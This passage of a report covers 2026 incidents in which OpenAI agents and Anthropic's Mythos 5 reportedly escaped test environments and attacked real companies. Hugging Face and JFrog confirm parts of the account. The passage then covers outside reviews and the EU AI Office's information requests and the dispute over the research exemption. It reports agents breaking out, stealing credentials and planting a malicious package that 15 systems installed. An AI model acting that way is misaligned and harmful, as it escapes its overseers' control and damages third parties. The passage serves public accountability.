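Two other companies have confirmed parts of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face detected the break-in and published a notice before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. When the two companies compared evidence, the address of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, and both had found the same stolen credentials. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in its software. Hugging Face and JFrog have their own records and interests, so their findings are strong evidence that the agents got out and of how they did it.

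Information about the boundary came almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. The full report appeared a month later. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out an independent review that focused more on the models' behaviour than on the network.

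Outsiders had less evidence in Anthropic's case, because the first two organisations it contacted had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic published a record of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, so other researchers can check Anthropic's interpretation. It also agreed to let METR, initially for eight weeks, examine records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. METR could look for incidents that Anthropic missed, though it can't read hundreds of millions of records by hand.

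None of this lets the public confirm that the rebuilt environments are sealed. Confirming it would require an independent tester to try the connections from inside and repeat the test after important changes.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission may be able to demand some of this evidence. Its AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can require technical documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model directly and appoint independent experts to help. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said that a developer can be fined for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. But the office's power to evaluate a model does not clearly extend to inspecting the network where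 the developer tests it.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the office considered these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

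The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation of both companies. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales if it finds that the company broke the rules.

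The main legal dispute is whether the act applies. According to MLex (2026), the act exempts "research, testing and development" of AI systems and models that are not yet on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's powers point out that both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

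The wording is compatible with both views. OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend to test anything in real-world conditions, but their models attacked real companies. The exemption may also apply more clearly to some of the models than to others. OpenAI never planned to release the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI's first disclosure distinguished it from the "pre-release model". If the exemption covers a test because the developer meant to contain it, the AI Office may have little power to demand proof of containment until after a model has escaped.
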